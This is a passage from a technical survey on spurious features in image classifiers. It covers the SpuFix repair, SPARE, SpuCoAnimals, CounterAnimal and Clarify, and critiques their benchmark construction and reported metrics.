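Pre-training on ImageNet-21k helps, probably in part because that dataset has classes for flags, bird feeders and eucalyptus. ImageNet's 1,000 classes do not include bird feeders, so *hummingbird* may be the best label available to a network that has to choose among them. Fine-tuning on ImageNet removes some of the benefit, and the AUC for classes such as *flagpole* and *bakery* can then be as low as 0.5.

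Neuhaus and colleagues conclude that spurious features are mainly a problem of the training set, but their figures suggest that this understates the role of training. Ordinary networks trained on the same ImageNet photographs range from 0.748 to 0.882, a wider spread than the 0.107 that ConvNeXt-L gained from pre-training.

A classifier can have a high AUC and still make many errors, because AUC depends only on which photographs get higher probabilities. ConvNeXt-L, pre-trained on ImageNet-21k, had an AUC of 0.93 for *quill*, but it classified more than 70% of the cue photographs, which show handwriting without a quill, as quills. It gave them only slightly lower probabilities than it gave real quills. An AUC can also be low because a classifier gives low probabilities to the real objects, which may account for some of the adversarially trained network's poor result.

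### SpuFix

Because the class score is a sum of contributions, one can remove a spurious contribution without training anything. SpuFix, the repair that Neuhaus and colleagues propose, subtracts it whenever it is positive:

$$f_c^{\text{SpuFix}}(x)=f_c(x)-\sum_{l\in H_c}\max\{\alpha_l(x),0\}$$

where $H_c$ is the set of directions labeled spurious for the class. In the two-neuron example, the hummingbird score falls by 7. A photograph with less than the average amount of feeder has a negative contribution, which SpuFix leaves alone.

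Another network has different neurons, so the method has to find the matching direction. If $\tilde\psi_c$ holds the other network's weighted features, that direction is

$$b_l\propto\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}\alpha_l(x_i)\,\big(\tilde\psi_c(x_i)-\overline{\tilde\psi}_c\big)$$

scaled to length 1. Each training image of the class pulls $b_l$ towards its own features in proportion to how strongly the original network detected the cue. This requires running the training images through the new network but no new labels. If a class has several spurious directions, their counterparts may overlap, so the method fits them jointly to avoid subtracting the same evidence twice.

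| Network | mAUC before | mAUC after | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 0.630 | 0.763 | 57.4 | 56.8 |
| ResNet-101 | 0.748 | 0.795 | 82.8 | 82.8 |
| VOLO-D5 | 0.882 | 0.907 | 87.1 | 87.1 |
| ViT-B | 0.850 | 0.859 | 81.1 | 81.1 |
| ViT-B, pre-trained on ImageNet-21k | 0.917 | 0.925 | 86.0 | 85.9 |

The network used to find the directions improved most. Its AUC for *flagpole* rose from 0.279 to 0.819, so before the repair it had usually given photographs of flags without poles a higher flagpole probability than photographs of flagpoles. The repair lowered its accuracy by 0.6 percentage points, or about 300 of the 50,000 validation photographs. Neuhaus and colleagues regard this as rather a good sign, since in classes such as *puck* the usual cropping often removes the object and leaves only the cue to support the right answer.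 For most other networks, accuracy hardly changed, but the gains in mAUC were much smaller.

Both SpuFix and the data set rely on $\alpha_l$, so results on the data set could overstate how well SpuFix works. The thirty photographs collected without a network again provide a check. On these, SpuFix reduced the number of false predictions from six to three for feeders, from eight to four for canalside buildings and from seven to none for flags.

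Reweighting ImageNet's photographs would be a poor substitute here. It could make hummingbirds without feeders count for more, but it couldn't supply the missing photographs of feeders without hummingbirds. The empty groups in Waterbirds pose the same problem. Neuhaus and colleagues also considered using $\alpha_l$ to find training images with the cue and give them less weight, but decided this would still take too much manual labeling.

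SpuFix has the opposite limitation, since it can only lower class scores. A hummingbird photographed with no feeder in view keeps its original hummingbird score. If the classifier got that photograph wrong, SpuFix can correct it only by lowering the score of the class it chose. Its small loss of accuracy is therefore not directly comparable with the 1 to 3 points lost by tuning on low-ranked images in *Spuriosity Rankings*, where the aim was to recognise objects that lacked the cue.

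### What each test misses

Comparing a majority and a minority split shows whether the classifier needs the cue when the object is present. Photographs of the cue alone test whether it is enough to make the classifier predict the class. A classifier can pass either test and fail the other. Suppose a classifier adds up the evidence for a class and predicts that class when the total exceeds 5, the score of the strongest competing class.

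| | Object alone | Object and cue | Cue alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object adds 8, cue adds 6 | 8, correct | 14, correct | 6, false prediction |
| Object adds 4, cue adds 3 | 4, missed | 7, correct | 3, no false prediction |

In the first row, the classifier recognises every object with or without the cue, so the gap between the splits is zero, but the cue is still harmful. In the second row, the gap is 100 points, but the cue alone never makes the classifier predict the class.

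A class extension can go unnoticed on ImageNet because every validation photograph is supposed to contain an object from one of the 1,000 classes, so a photograph of a feeder in an empty garden doesn't belong in the set. Neuhaus and colleagues point out that developers may therefore discover this kind of shortcut only after deployment. Shared features are easier to detect. If water jets make a classifier mistake fountains for fireboats, its accuracy will be lower on fountains with jets than on those without, a negative gap like the one for car wheels.

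Photographs that show the cue without the object are easy to find for graffiti but hard to find for a small object that is almost always part of the scene. The search also covered only ten directions per class in a single network, so a cue that had no effect on this network could still cause errors in another.

### Multimodal language models and the same 100 classes

Hosseini and colleagues (2025) ran both kinds of test on multimodal language models with SpurLens, which ranks images using an object detector. They tested the 100 classes from Spurious ImageNet. For the test without the object, they sampled 5,000 ImageNet photographs from outside each class and compared the 50 that showed a suggested cue most strongly with the 50 that showed it least. The table gives the percentage of times each model answered that the object was there.

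| Model | Object and cue | Object, no cue | Cue, no object | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 98.4 | 91.7 | 12.1 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3.5 | 97.0 | 83.3 | 18.8 | 1.9 |
| Llama-3.2 | 90.6 | 72.9 | 9.0 | 0.5 |
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 93.0 | 77.3 | 18.4 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.7 | 83.8 | 5.2 | 0.2 |

All five models fail both tests to some degree. Hosseini and colleagues write that cues make false answers at least 18 times as common on ImageNet, but their table gives a factor of about 10 for Qwen3.5, the newest model. The exact factors don't mean much, because they come from dividing by very small rates and the researchers picked the cue with the largest gap for each class.

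Some apparent errors may also be correct answers, because a photograph labeled with another class can still contain the object. This is more likely when the usual cue is present. Hosseini and colleagues left three classes out of a similar test on COCO, another image dataset, because of missing labels.

One comparison of prompts used photographs from Spurious ImageNet, which two people had checked to confirm that the object was absent. Qwen2-VL, Llama-3.2 and LLaVA-v1.6 wrongly reported the object in 9.5%, 11.0% and 12.5% of the photographs with cues. These rates rose to 16.4%, 15.1% and 24.6% when the prompt told the models to avoid misleading backgrounds, and fell to 4.0%, 7.6% and 5.6% when it instead asked them to describe the image first. But on Hard ImageNet, asking for a description also lowered Qwen2-VL's recognition of objects without their cues from 91.9% to 82.3%, and LLaVA's from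 85.2% to 72.0%. Describing the image first probably made these two models less likely to answer yes in general.

### Looking for shortcuts inside the network

Two recent studies search for the same shortcuts in a network's intermediate layers, which PCA on the last layer can't cover. Both train a second network to represent the first one's activations with a small number of active features that people can interpret, then trace how these features affect one another. The resulting graph is called a circuit.

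*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) traced circuits in a vision transformer for seven ImageNet classes with known shortcuts. In the circuit for one photograph of a freight car, the freight-car feature took input from features for graffiti, containers and wheels. Switching off the spurious feature in each class, which a person had to identify, raised the mAUC from 0.854 to 0.904 and lowered accuracy from 84.9% to 84.8%. SpuFix reached 0.917 with the same accuracy, but it needs all of a class's training images to find the spurious direction, whereas the circuit method needed only one photograph.

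Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, try to automate that step. They estimate from the weights how strongly each feature influences the main feature for a class, and count how often the two are active together in photographs of the class from three data sets. A feature that has a strong influence but rarely appears with the object counts as spurious. In a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, this rule picked out graffiti for *freight car* and bird feeders for *hummingbird*.

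Both shortcuts were already known, so the result is better evidence that they persist in another kind of network than that the method can discover new ones. Chen and colleagues classify a feature as causal if it has a strong influence and often appears with the object. This rule suits rare cues such as feeders, but it could easily count snow as causal in photographs of skis.

They also tested a repair on Waterbirds, using CLIP with a trained last layer. They compared the circuit for photographs with water backgrounds with the circuit for photographs with land backgrounds, and suppressed the features that appeared in only one of the two. Accuracy rose from 48% to 71% on waterbirds on land and fell from 98% to 95% on landbirds on land. Suppressing the same number of randomly chosen active features lowered accuracy on waterbirds on land to 22%, so the gain depended on which features were suppressed.

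*UNBOX* (2026) describes in words what a classifier responds to, without looking inside it. Its descriptions suggest that ImageNet's *space bar* class responds to scenes of typing whether or not the key is visible, and that *baseball player* responds to outdoor sports in general. When a description doesn't match the class name, the paper suggests that the description may be accurate and the classifier biased. But the mismatch could also come from a poor description. Photographs of people typing with the space bar out of view would help to show which explanation is right.

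## Animals photographed in unusual surroundings

Animals are photographed in more than one setting, so ordinary photographs already contain the unusual combinations of animal and background that ImageNet-9's makers created by pasting. These photographs still have to be sorted into majority and minority splits, and the table shows how three projects did this. In all three, a model helped form the groups, which affects how to read the results.

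| | Restricted ImageNet, with SPARE | SpuCoAnimals | CounterAnimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | Nine merged ImageNet classes | Four merged ImageNet classes | 45 ImageNet animals, from the nature site iNaturalist |
| What forms the groups | The outputs of the network in training | CLIP, by matching captions about the background | Hand-labeled backgrounds, then one CLIP model's accuracy |

### Clustering a network's early outputs

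Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, proposed SPARE, short for "separate early and resample". It relies on the tendency of networks to learn easy cues first. For a simplified two-class network, they prove that early in training the core feature and the cue contribute to the score of class $c$ roughly as follows:

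$$f_t(\text{core})\propto t\,\lVert v_{\text{core}}\rVert^2\,\frac{n_c}{n},\qquad f_t(\text{cue})\propto t\,\lVert v_{\text{cue}}\rVert^2\,\frac{n_{c,\text{cue}}-n_{c',\text{cue}}}{n}$$

Here $t$ is the number of training steps, $\lVert v\rVert$ is the strength of a feature in the image, $n_c$ is the number of images in class $c$, and $n_{c,\text{cue}}$ and $n_{c',\text{cue}}$ are the numbers of images with the cue in class $c$ and in the other class, $c'$.

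Suppose 950 of 1,000 insects sit on green leaves and 50 on mud, while 950 of 1,000 frogs sit on mud and 50 on leaves. Let the squared strength be 2 for either background and 1 for the animal. At some early step, an insect's body adds $1\times1000/2000=0.5$ to its insect score. A leaf adds $2\times(950-50)/2000=0.9$, and mud subtracts 0.9. Insects on leaves therefore score 1.4 and insects on mud −0.4, so an algorithm that clusters the scores can separate them even if nobody has identified the background as the cue. The clustering has to happen early because the network later memorises the minority images.

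SPARE trains for a few epochs and clusters each class's outputs. It chooses the number of clusters by the silhouette score, which measures how much better images fit their own cluster than the nearest other one. It then trains on images drawn with probability

$$p_i=\frac{|V_i|^{-\lambda}}{\sum_k|V_k|^{-\lambda}}$$

where $|V_i|$ is the size of the cluster that contains image $i$ and the sum runs over the images of the same class. With $\lambda=1$, every cluster in a class supplies equally many images. Yang and colleagues raised $\lambda$ to 2 or 3 when the clusters overlapped. For two clusters of 18,974 and 7,026 images, an image from the smaller one is 2.7 times as likely to come up at $\lambda=1$ and 7.3 times as likely at $\lambda=2$.

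On Waterbirds, SPARE reached a worst-group accuracy of 91.6%, compared with 62.6% for standard training. It took 76 minutes, compared with 72 for standard training and over nine hours for Just Train Twice. On UrbanCars, SPARE's background, object and combined gaps were −5.3, −3.1 and −8.9 points, so it didn't reduce reliance on one shortcut by increasing reliance on the other. Those gaps imply a worst-group accuracy of about 88%, although the paper's main comparison lists 76.9%. Both figures are far above the 55.8% for Just Train Twice. SPARE trained without group labels in these tests, but Yang and colleagues used group-labeled validation images to choose when to cluster.

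### Green leaves and insects

Restricted ImageNet has nine classes (dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab and insect) and no group labels. Yang and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on it from scratch and inspected the clusters after 2, 4, 6 and 8 epochs. They looked first at clusters that the network often misclassified, and noticed that it mistook many frogs for insects. At epoch 8, the insect class had split into clusters of 18,974 and 7,026 images. The clustering did not identify what the images shared, so a person had to recognise the green leaves in one cluster. The network classified practically all of the larger cluster correctly but only 36% of the smaller one. Heat maps highlighted the leaf rather than the insect, and still did so at the end of training.

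The researchers then labeled the backgrounds of the insect and frog photographs by hand and compared SPARE with other methods. In the table, "minority found" is the share of minority images that a method placed in its minority group. All figures are percentages.

| Method | Minority found | Total accuracy | Insect minority | Frog minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | – | 96.0 | 91.7 | 80.8 |
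| Class balancing | – | 95.9 | 93.7 | 80.8 |
| EIIL | 78.8 | 93.1 | 88.3 | 69.2 |
| Just Train Twice | 82.6 | 92.8 | 75.0 | 92.3 |
| GEORGE | 85.4 | 94.8 | 89.4 | 80.8 |
| SPARE | 92.8 | 95.4 | 92.9 | 92.3 |

SPARE raised accuracy by 1.2 points on the insect minority and 11.5 points on the frog minority, but lowered total accuracy by 0.6 points. Class balancing, which draws equally many images from each class and ignores groups, did better on insects and lowered total accuracy by only 0.1 points. The case for SPARE therefore depends on the frog result. ImageNet's validation set has only 150 frog photographs, and the frog accuracies in the table match 18, 21 and 24 correct answers out of 26. If the minority has 26 photographs, the 11.5-point gain means that SPARE classified three more of them correctly.

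Among the rival methods, EIIL looks for groups on which a briefly trained network behaves differently, and here its second group contained only images that the network misclassified. Just Train Twice also upweights errors, and both methods lost about 3 points of overall accuracy. Mislabeled photographs are a likely cause, as with the tuning on misclassified images in *Spuriosity Rankings*. GEORGE clusters the network's features at the end of training instead of the beginning, and it lowered accuracy on the insect minority too.

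The comparison favors SPARE in one respect, because the hand labels describe a cue that SPARE's clusters had revealed. A method that found a different cue would get no credit for it. But the other methods could use those labels to choose their settings, and SPARE didn't.

### SpuCoAnimals

In *Towards Mitigating Spurious Correlations in the Wild* (2023), Joshi, Yang and colleagues at the same UCLA laboratory built a larger test by merging ImageNet classes into landbirds, waterbirds, small dogs and big dogs. CLIP grouped the photographs by matching each one to the best caption, such as "forest background" or "lake background" for birds and "couch background" or "park background" for dogs. Each class has 10,000 training images with its usual background and 500 with the other background. The test set has 500 images per group, so chance affects the results much less than with the frogs.

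The table shows the accuracy of a ResNet-18, in percent, after standard training from scratch.

| Class | Usual background | Majority split | Minority split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | Land | 78.8 | 33.2 |
| Waterbirds | Water | 86.3 | 12.5 |
| Small dogs | Indoors | 89.9 | 8.3 |
| Big dogs | Outdoors | 78.9 | 10.2 |

On three of the minority splits, the network scored below the 25% expected from guessing among four classes. The next table compares the repairs.

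| Method | Group labels for fitting | Worst group (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | None | 9.5 | 84.6 |
| Just Train Twice | None | 11.8 | 60.6 |
| EIIL | None | 12.9 | 69.4 |
| SPARE | None | 31.2 | 46.8 |
| Group DRO | All training images | 36.7 | 50.7 |
| Group balancing | All training images | 41.1 | 49.9 |
| Group balancing, with altered copies of images | All training images | 49.1 | 59.9 |
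| Last-layer retraining | Validation images | 42.6 | 69.0 |

The reported average must give more weight to the majority splits, because a plain average over the eight groups would be about 50% for standard training. Every repair lowered the reported average by at least 15 points, much more than on Waterbirds or CelebA. Last-layer retraining offers the best compromise between average and worst-group accuracy, although the validation set contains only 25 images from each minority group. Even the best worst-group accuracy, 49.1%, is no better than a classifier would get by telling birds from dogs and then guessing at random between the two remaining classes.

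Group balancing, which draws equally many images from each group, did better than group DRO. Joshi and colleagues explain that in balanced batches, the network sees each minority image 20 times as often as a majority image and soon fits the minority images. The majority groups then have the higher loss, so group DRO shifts weight back to them.

Joshi and colleagues trained from scratch because a network pretrained on ImageNet may already have learned the core features. When they also repeated the Waterbirds tests without pretraining, none of the repairs got above 52% worst-group accuracy, about the same as guessing between two classes. With a pretrained network, the repairs had reached 83% to 93%. Much of the success on Waterbirds therefore depends on what the network learned from ImageNet.

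SpuCoAnimals is difficult partly because of how its classes are defined. The big dogs include pugs and affenpinschers, while the small dogs include Ibizan hounds. Bustards, which live on dry grassland, count as waterbirds. A network can't learn a consistent core feature from such labels, so they account for part of the low minority accuracy. CLIP's group labels may also be systematically wrong, since a duck could lead CLIP to assign "lake background" even when no lake is in view.

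### How CounterAnimal chose its backgrounds

*A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) tests CLIP on a dataset called CounterAnimal. The researchers collected the 300 to 800 most recent iNaturalist photographs for each of many ImageNet animals. They removed photographs that were unclear or in which the animal was small or largely hidden, then labeled each background by hand as snow, grass, water, sky and so on.

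The two splits are based on the accuracy of one CLIP model, a ViT-B/32 trained on 400 million LAION images, with all 1,000 ImageNet class names as possible answers. Classes were kept if accuracy differed by more than 5 points between backgrounds. For each class, the background with the highest accuracy became the common split and the one with the lowest became the uncommon split. This left 45 classes, with 7,174 photographs in the common splits and 5,926 in the uncommon ones. For polar bears, accuracy was 97.6% on snow and 70.9% on grass. For vultures, it was 87.8% against the sky and 41.8% in trees.

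A "common" background is therefore one on which this model did well. This is usually where the animal lives, but for scorpions and centipedes it is indoors.

Every model that Wang and colleagues tested was less accurate on the uncommon backgrounds. The table gives accuracies in percent for some of these models. DataComp and DFN are filtered collections of captioned images. The last column gives the drop in accuracy on uncommon backgrounds when the researchers used OpenAI's set of prompts for CLIP instead of the single prompt "A photo of" followed by the class name.

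| Model and training data | Common | Uncommon | Drop | Drop with OpenAI's prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32, LAION-400M (chose the splits) | 67.1 | 37.0 | 30.2 | 23.5 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32, LAION-2B | 72.9 | 48.7 | 24.2 | 20.3 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16, OpenAI | 73.1 | 56.6 | 16.5 | 16.0 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, OpenAI | 85.4 | 70.3 | 15.1 | 12.5 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, DataComp | 89.3 | 79.9 | 9.4 | 8.4 |
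| CLIP ViT-H/14, DFN-5B | 88.6 | 79.1 | 9.4 | 6.1 |
| VGG-11, ImageNet | 73.4 | 56.1 | 17.3 | – |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 81.4 | 66.1 | 15.4 | – |
| ViT-B/32, ImageNet | 79.8 | 64.4 | 15.5 | – |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 85.0 | 75.0 | 10.0 | – |
| ConvNeXt-L, ImageNet | 89.1 | 81.5 | 7.7 | – |

Larger CLIP models had smaller drops. Among those trained on LAION-2B, the drop fell from 20.0 points for ViT-B/16 to 10.6 for the largest model. Increasing the training data from 400 million to 2 billion LAION images only reduced the drop for ViT-B/16 from 20.9 to 20.0 points, while using filtered data reduced it to 16.1 and 14.4. Sarridis and colleagues also found that filtering helped on UrbanCars, but their results for model size disagree with these.

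Wang and colleagues also argue that the way CLIP learns does not protect it from spurious correlations. They prove that a simplified linear version of CLIP learns to match a caption to the background when the two occur together often enough in training. They also fine-tuned CLIP on images whose background color matched the class 80% of the time. The resulting model was no more robust than one given ordinary supervised fine-tuning, even when the captions named the color.

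### Is CLIP more robust than ImageNet-trained models?

Before CounterAnimal, most evidence favored CLIP. It did far better than ImageNet-trained models on altered or unusual versions of ImageNet. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) removed the training images that most resembled the test sets, and CLIP kept most of its advantage, so that resemblance was not the main reason for it. *Spuriosity Rankings* compared 89 models and also found that zero-shot CLIP did better on images without the spurious cue than its other results predicted.

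Wang and colleagues point out that researchers built most of these tests around the weaknesses of ImageNet-trained models. The first version of their own paper, *Do CLIPs Always Generalize Better than ImageNet Models?*, claimed that ImageNet-trained models are more robust than CLIP. The later version limits that claim to the correlations that CounterAnimal captures.

That limit is necessary because CounterAnimal has the opposite bias. Suppose an animal appears on four backgrounds, with 150 photographs of each, and a model's true accuracy is 70% on all of them. The model's measured accuracy on the best and worst backgrounds will typically differ by about 8 points by chance, enough to pass the 5-point threshold. Chance can't explain an average drop of 30 points, but it inflates the drop for the model used to choose the splits. It also inflates the drop for models that fail on the same photographs,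 and other CLIP models are more likely to do so than ImageNet-trained ones.

The results for ViT-B/32 fit this account. The drop is 30.2 points for the model used to choose the splits, 24.2 for CLIP trained on a larger LAION collection, and 15.5 for the version trained on ImageNet. CLIP-specific shortcuts would produce the same pattern, so these results can't distinguish between the two explanations. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they deliberately biased the data set towards CLIP, so they left ViT-B/32 and LAION-400M out of their comparisons of scale. The bias still affects the comparison between CLIP and ImageNet-trained models.

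Even with this bias, models from the two families that have similar accuracy on common backgrounds also have similar accuracy on uncommon ones. OpenAI's ViT-B/16 and VGG-11 both score about 73% on common backgrounds and are nearly equal on uncommon ones. Among models that score about 89% on common backgrounds, ConvNeXt-L leads the DataComp model by 1.6 points on uncommon ones. The largest gap is between models that score about 85%, where the ImageNet-trained ViT-B/16 leads OpenAI's ViT-L/14 by 4.7 points.

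Prompts also matter. With OpenAI's prompts, a high-resolution CLIP model trained on DFN-5B dropped by only 4.2 points, less than any ImageNet-trained model in the study. CLIP relies on class names, unlike an ImageNet-trained classifier, so when a name fits the photograph poorly, a change of background is more likely to cause an error. The model used to choose the splits recognised only 34% of jaguars even on their common background, perhaps because "jaguar" is also the name of a car.

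*From What to How* (2025) supports this distinction. It examined parts of CLIP that contributed unexpectedly to confident predictions, and found over 220 failures, with causes including ambiguous names such as "crane", writing in images and spurious visual cues. CLIP was better than linear classifiers at telling real class images from images of spurious cues, but much worse when the problem was an ambiguous name or writing. Some of the spurious cues came from the list by Neuhaus and colleagues, who had found them in an ImageNet-trained network, so this test may favor CLIP.

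Unusual surroundings clearly can cause CLIP models to misclassify animals. But neither CLIP models nor ImageNet classifiers have proved more robust regardless of which models' errors were used to build the test.

### Do the drops come from the background?

An animal's appearance often changes with its background. A vulture photographed against the sky is usually flying, while one in a tree is perched. Arctic foxes and ptarmigans, commonly pictured on snow and less often on grass, are white in winter and brown in summer. The model used to choose the splits recognised 67.5% of Arctic foxes on snow and 26.1% on grass, and the brown coat could account for much of that difference.

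Two replies from 2025 tested how much the background matters. One of them, *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, used a method called OCCAM to mask out the surroundings before classification. For some CLIP models, the gap between common and uncommon splits hardly changed, staying at around 10 points for a ViT-L/14 trained on DataComp and 6 points for a ViT-H/14 trained on DFN-5B. Masks can leave traces of the surroundings, but a strong background effect should still have shrunk noticeably, so reliance on backgrounds can't be the whole explanation for those models.

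*Concept Regions Matter* (2025) reached a similar conclusion by masking groups of related pixels and measuring how CLIP's answers changed. It attributes many of the errors on CounterAnimal to viewpoint, the size of the animal in the picture, and confusion between similar species. Its benchmark, COVAR, varies these factors systematically for each kind of object. However, COVAR's images are synthetic, so it lacks CounterAnimal's main advantage, the use of real photographs.

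Researchers still use CounterAnimal in 2026, sometimes with more confidence than its construction justifies. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that steer image representations, describes the common split as animals in their typical habitat and trains on it. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) pairs similar animals, such as ptarmigans and prairie chickens, and trains a classifier on photographs in which each animal appears on only one background. The test set swaps the backgrounds and adds some photographs with the original pairing. According to the paper, a model must use features of the animal itself to succeed on the swapped photographs, and any model that relies on the background will fail. But a classifier that recognised ptarmigans by their white winter plumage would also fail on brown ptarmigans in grass, even if it ignored the snow.

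## Thirty-one splits described in words

CounterAnimal relied on hand labels for thousands of backgrounds. The method in *Clarify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2024) requires only one short phrase per class. A person compares the photographs that a classifier gets right with those it gets wrong and writes down what the errors have in common. CLIP then finds other photographs that match the phrase. Lee and colleagues listed 31 such splits in ImageNet and retrained a classifier to do better on them.

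### From a phrase to a split

The Clarify interface shows one class at a time, with correctly classified validation images on the left and misclassified ones on the right. The user completes the sentence "The AI is often wrong on images that have ___ in it." CLIP turns each image $I$ into a vector $e_i$ and the phrase $T$ into a vector $e_t$, and the program computes

$$\text{sim}(I,T)=\frac{e_i\cdot e_t}{\lVert e_i\rVert\,\lVert e_t\rVert}$$

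The score is the cosine of the angle between the image and phrase vectors, and it is higher when the phrase suits the image better. Photographs with a car might score around 0.25 against "car" and photographs without one around 0.18, while another phrase could have a quite different range. Each phrase therefore needs its own threshold $\tau$ for deciding whether the thing it describes is present. The user can set the threshold after looking at some examples, or let the program choose it.

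The interface then shows the images above and below the threshold, along with a score for how well the phrase separates errors from correct answers. If CLIP has picked the wrong images, the user can try another wording, such as "crimson" instead of "red". If the images are right but the score is low, the phrase doesn't account for the errors, and the user has to look for another explanation.

Lee and colleagues tested the interface with 26 people who had some programming experience but didn't need to know anything about machine learning. The participants spent an average of 2.7 minutes on each of two data sets, Waterbirds and CelebA. Many wrote "forest" or "men", which describe the known minority groups. Others noticed that the classifier often missed darker shades of blond. Some phrases were useless, such as "birds" for a class of birds.

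### The error score

The score treats the phrase as a test for errors: images above the threshold are predicted errors, and the rest are predicted correct answers. Let $\text{Acc}_\tau$ be the balanced accuracy of this test, the average of its accuracy on the classifier's errors and its accuracy on the classifier's correct answers. Then

$$\text{Error score}=2\left(\max_\tau \text{Acc}_\tau-0.5\right)$$

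Suppose the classifier gets 30 of a class's 50 validation images right, and a phrase divides them like this at the best threshold:

| | Above the threshold | Below the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier wrong | 15 | 5 |
| Classifier right | 6 | 24 |

The phrase matches 15 of the 20 errors (75%) and excludes 24 of the 30 correct answers (80%). The balanced accuracy is 77.5%, and the error score is $2\times(0.775-0.5)=0.55$. Ordinary accuracy would be a poor measure. In a class with 40 correct answers and 10 errors, a phrase that matched no images would have 80% ordinary accuracy, but 50% balanced accuracy and an error score of zero.

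The error score simplifies to the share of errors above the threshold minus the share of correct answers above it, here $0.75-0.20=0.55$. A positive score means the classifier is less accurate on the images that match the phrase than on the others. In the example, accuracy is 6 out of 21 (29%) above the threshold and 24 out of 29 (83%) below it.

Lee and colleagues describe the scale as running from 0 for an uninformative phrase to 1 for a perfect one. But 0 is too low for an uninformative phrase, because the program picks the threshold that gives the highest score. In a class with 30 images classified correctly and 20 incorrectly, a phrase unrelated to the errors would average a little under 0.2, and the best of many such phrases would score higher.

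### Training on the worse half

Phrases and thresholds come from the validation images, but the repair uses the training images. CLIP scores every training image of the class against the phrase, and the threshold divides them into $D_>$ and $D_<$. With $\mathcal L(f_\theta,D)$ for the average loss on a set of images, training minimises

$$\max\big(\mathcal L(f_\theta,D_>),\;\mathcal L(f_\theta,D_<)\big)$$

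This is the group DRO objective with two groups. Instead of adjusting group weights gradually, the program takes the maximum afresh in each batch.

Suppose 90% of the training images for *sliding door* show doors in buildings, with an average loss of 0.3, and 10% show doors on cars, with an average loss of 3.0. Standard training gives the car doors 10% of the weight. Minimizing the larger of the two average losses instead gives them all the weight while their loss is higher, so training tends towards a point where the two losses are about equal.

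Clarify retrains only the last layer, like the method of Kirichenko and colleagues described earlier. They fitted that layer on a small set with known groups, whereas Clarify uses the full training set and groups inferred from words. Lee and colleagues also tried giving the two halves equal weight. They don't specify which version produced their ImageNet results, or how they combined the loss for the 31 classes with the loss for the other 969.

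### The search through ImageNet

For ImageNet, the classifier was a new linear layer trained on the frozen image features of CLIP ViT-L/14. The same CLIP model compared images with phrases. Lee and colleagues narrowed down the 1,000 classes before anyone looked at them:

1. They dropped classes with accuracy below 0.2 or above 0.8. With 50 validation images per class, this left classes with at least 10 correct and 10 incorrect answers to compare.
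2. For each remaining class, one program (BLIP) wrote captions for the images and another (KeyBERT) extracted up to 50 keywords from the captions.
3. They computed the error score of each keyword and kept the 100 classes whose best keyword scored highest.
4. They inspected those 100 classes in the interface, which suggested the ten best keywords for each.

The researchers, not the participants in the user study, did the annotation and ended up with phrases for 31 classes. This number is weak evidence of how common such splits are in ImageNet, because the search skipped every class with accuracy above 80% and examined only the most promising of the rest. A classifier can also rely on a spurious feature in a class with high accuracy. For example, water could help it recognise nearly every otter in the validation set.

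### Ten of the phrases

The table shows ten of the 31 phrases. The last column is an interpretation and doesn't come from Lee and colleagues.

| Class | Phrase | What the phrase describes |
|---|---|---|
| *sliding door* | car | What the door is attached to |
| *space bar* | computer mouse | A neighbouring object |
| *bighorn* | rocky hillside | Surroundings |
| *sidewinder* (a desert snake) | sand | Surroundings |
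| *weasel* | snow weasel | Surroundings, or a white winter coat |
| *bakery* | store front | The view from outside |
| *academic gown* | many people in robes | The number of people |
| *rifle* | wooden barrel | The object |
| *minivan* | black minivan | The object |
| *velvet* | pink velvet | The object |

Lee and colleagues call all 31 spurious features, but at least nine describe the object itself, so they aren't spurious by the object-based definition used in this report. These nine are the last three in the table, plus silver letter openers, red mushrooms, shining spotlights, tea cups, balls of wool and shaggy briards (a dog breed). A classifier that fails on black minivans still has a weakness worth knowing about, but the black paint is part of the minivan, unlike a hillside in a photo of a sheep.

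The clearest case is the sliding door class, which includes the side doors of vans as well as the glass house doors most people would think of. The classifier recognised sliding doors in buildings but got every sliding door on a car wrong. An annotator who sees glass doors on the left of the screen and vans on the right can type "car" within seconds. CLIP then finds the training images that show cars, and the new loss gives those images more weight whenever the classifier does worse on them.

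The word "car" describes the images that the classifier gets wrong, but it may not name the feature that the classifier relies on. The classifier may be using walls and rooms as evidence for *sliding door*. The spurious feature would then be the building, and the classifier would get car doors wrong because they lack it. Or the rest of the vehicle may be stronger evidence for another class, such as *minivan*, as with the car wheels in *Spuriosity Rankings*. Lee and colleagues attribute the errors to a negative correlation between cars and *sliding door* in the training set. That correlation fits both explanations, and the word "car" isn't enough to decide between them.

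### Minority by accuracy, not by count

In earlier sections, the minority split was the part of a class that breaks the usual correlation, and in Waterbirds it was also much smaller than the rest of the class. Lee and colleagues also use the terms "minority" and "majority", but they call a split "minority" because the classifier was less accurate on it. They don't report how many training images fall on either side of the threshold. Their released code is for the interface in their user study, so it doesn't provide those counts either.

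The group with lower accuracy can be the larger one. Suppose the classifier gets 15 of 50 images right, and a phrase matches 28 of the 35 errors and 3 of the 15 correct answers. The error score is $0.8-0.2=0.6$, higher than in the first example, but the "minority" now has 31 of the 50 images. Something like this may have happened with sidewinders, since they are desert snakes and most of the class's training images probably show them on sand.

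The list also doesn't show which half each phrase describes. It should be the half with lower accuracy, as with sliding doors, because users of the interface are asked to describe the errors. But the phrase for *loupe*, a small magnifier, may describe the easier half. The phrase is "person holding a magnifying glass", and in a separate test of the same class, the classifier was right on five of the seven images whose captions mentioned a magnifying glass.

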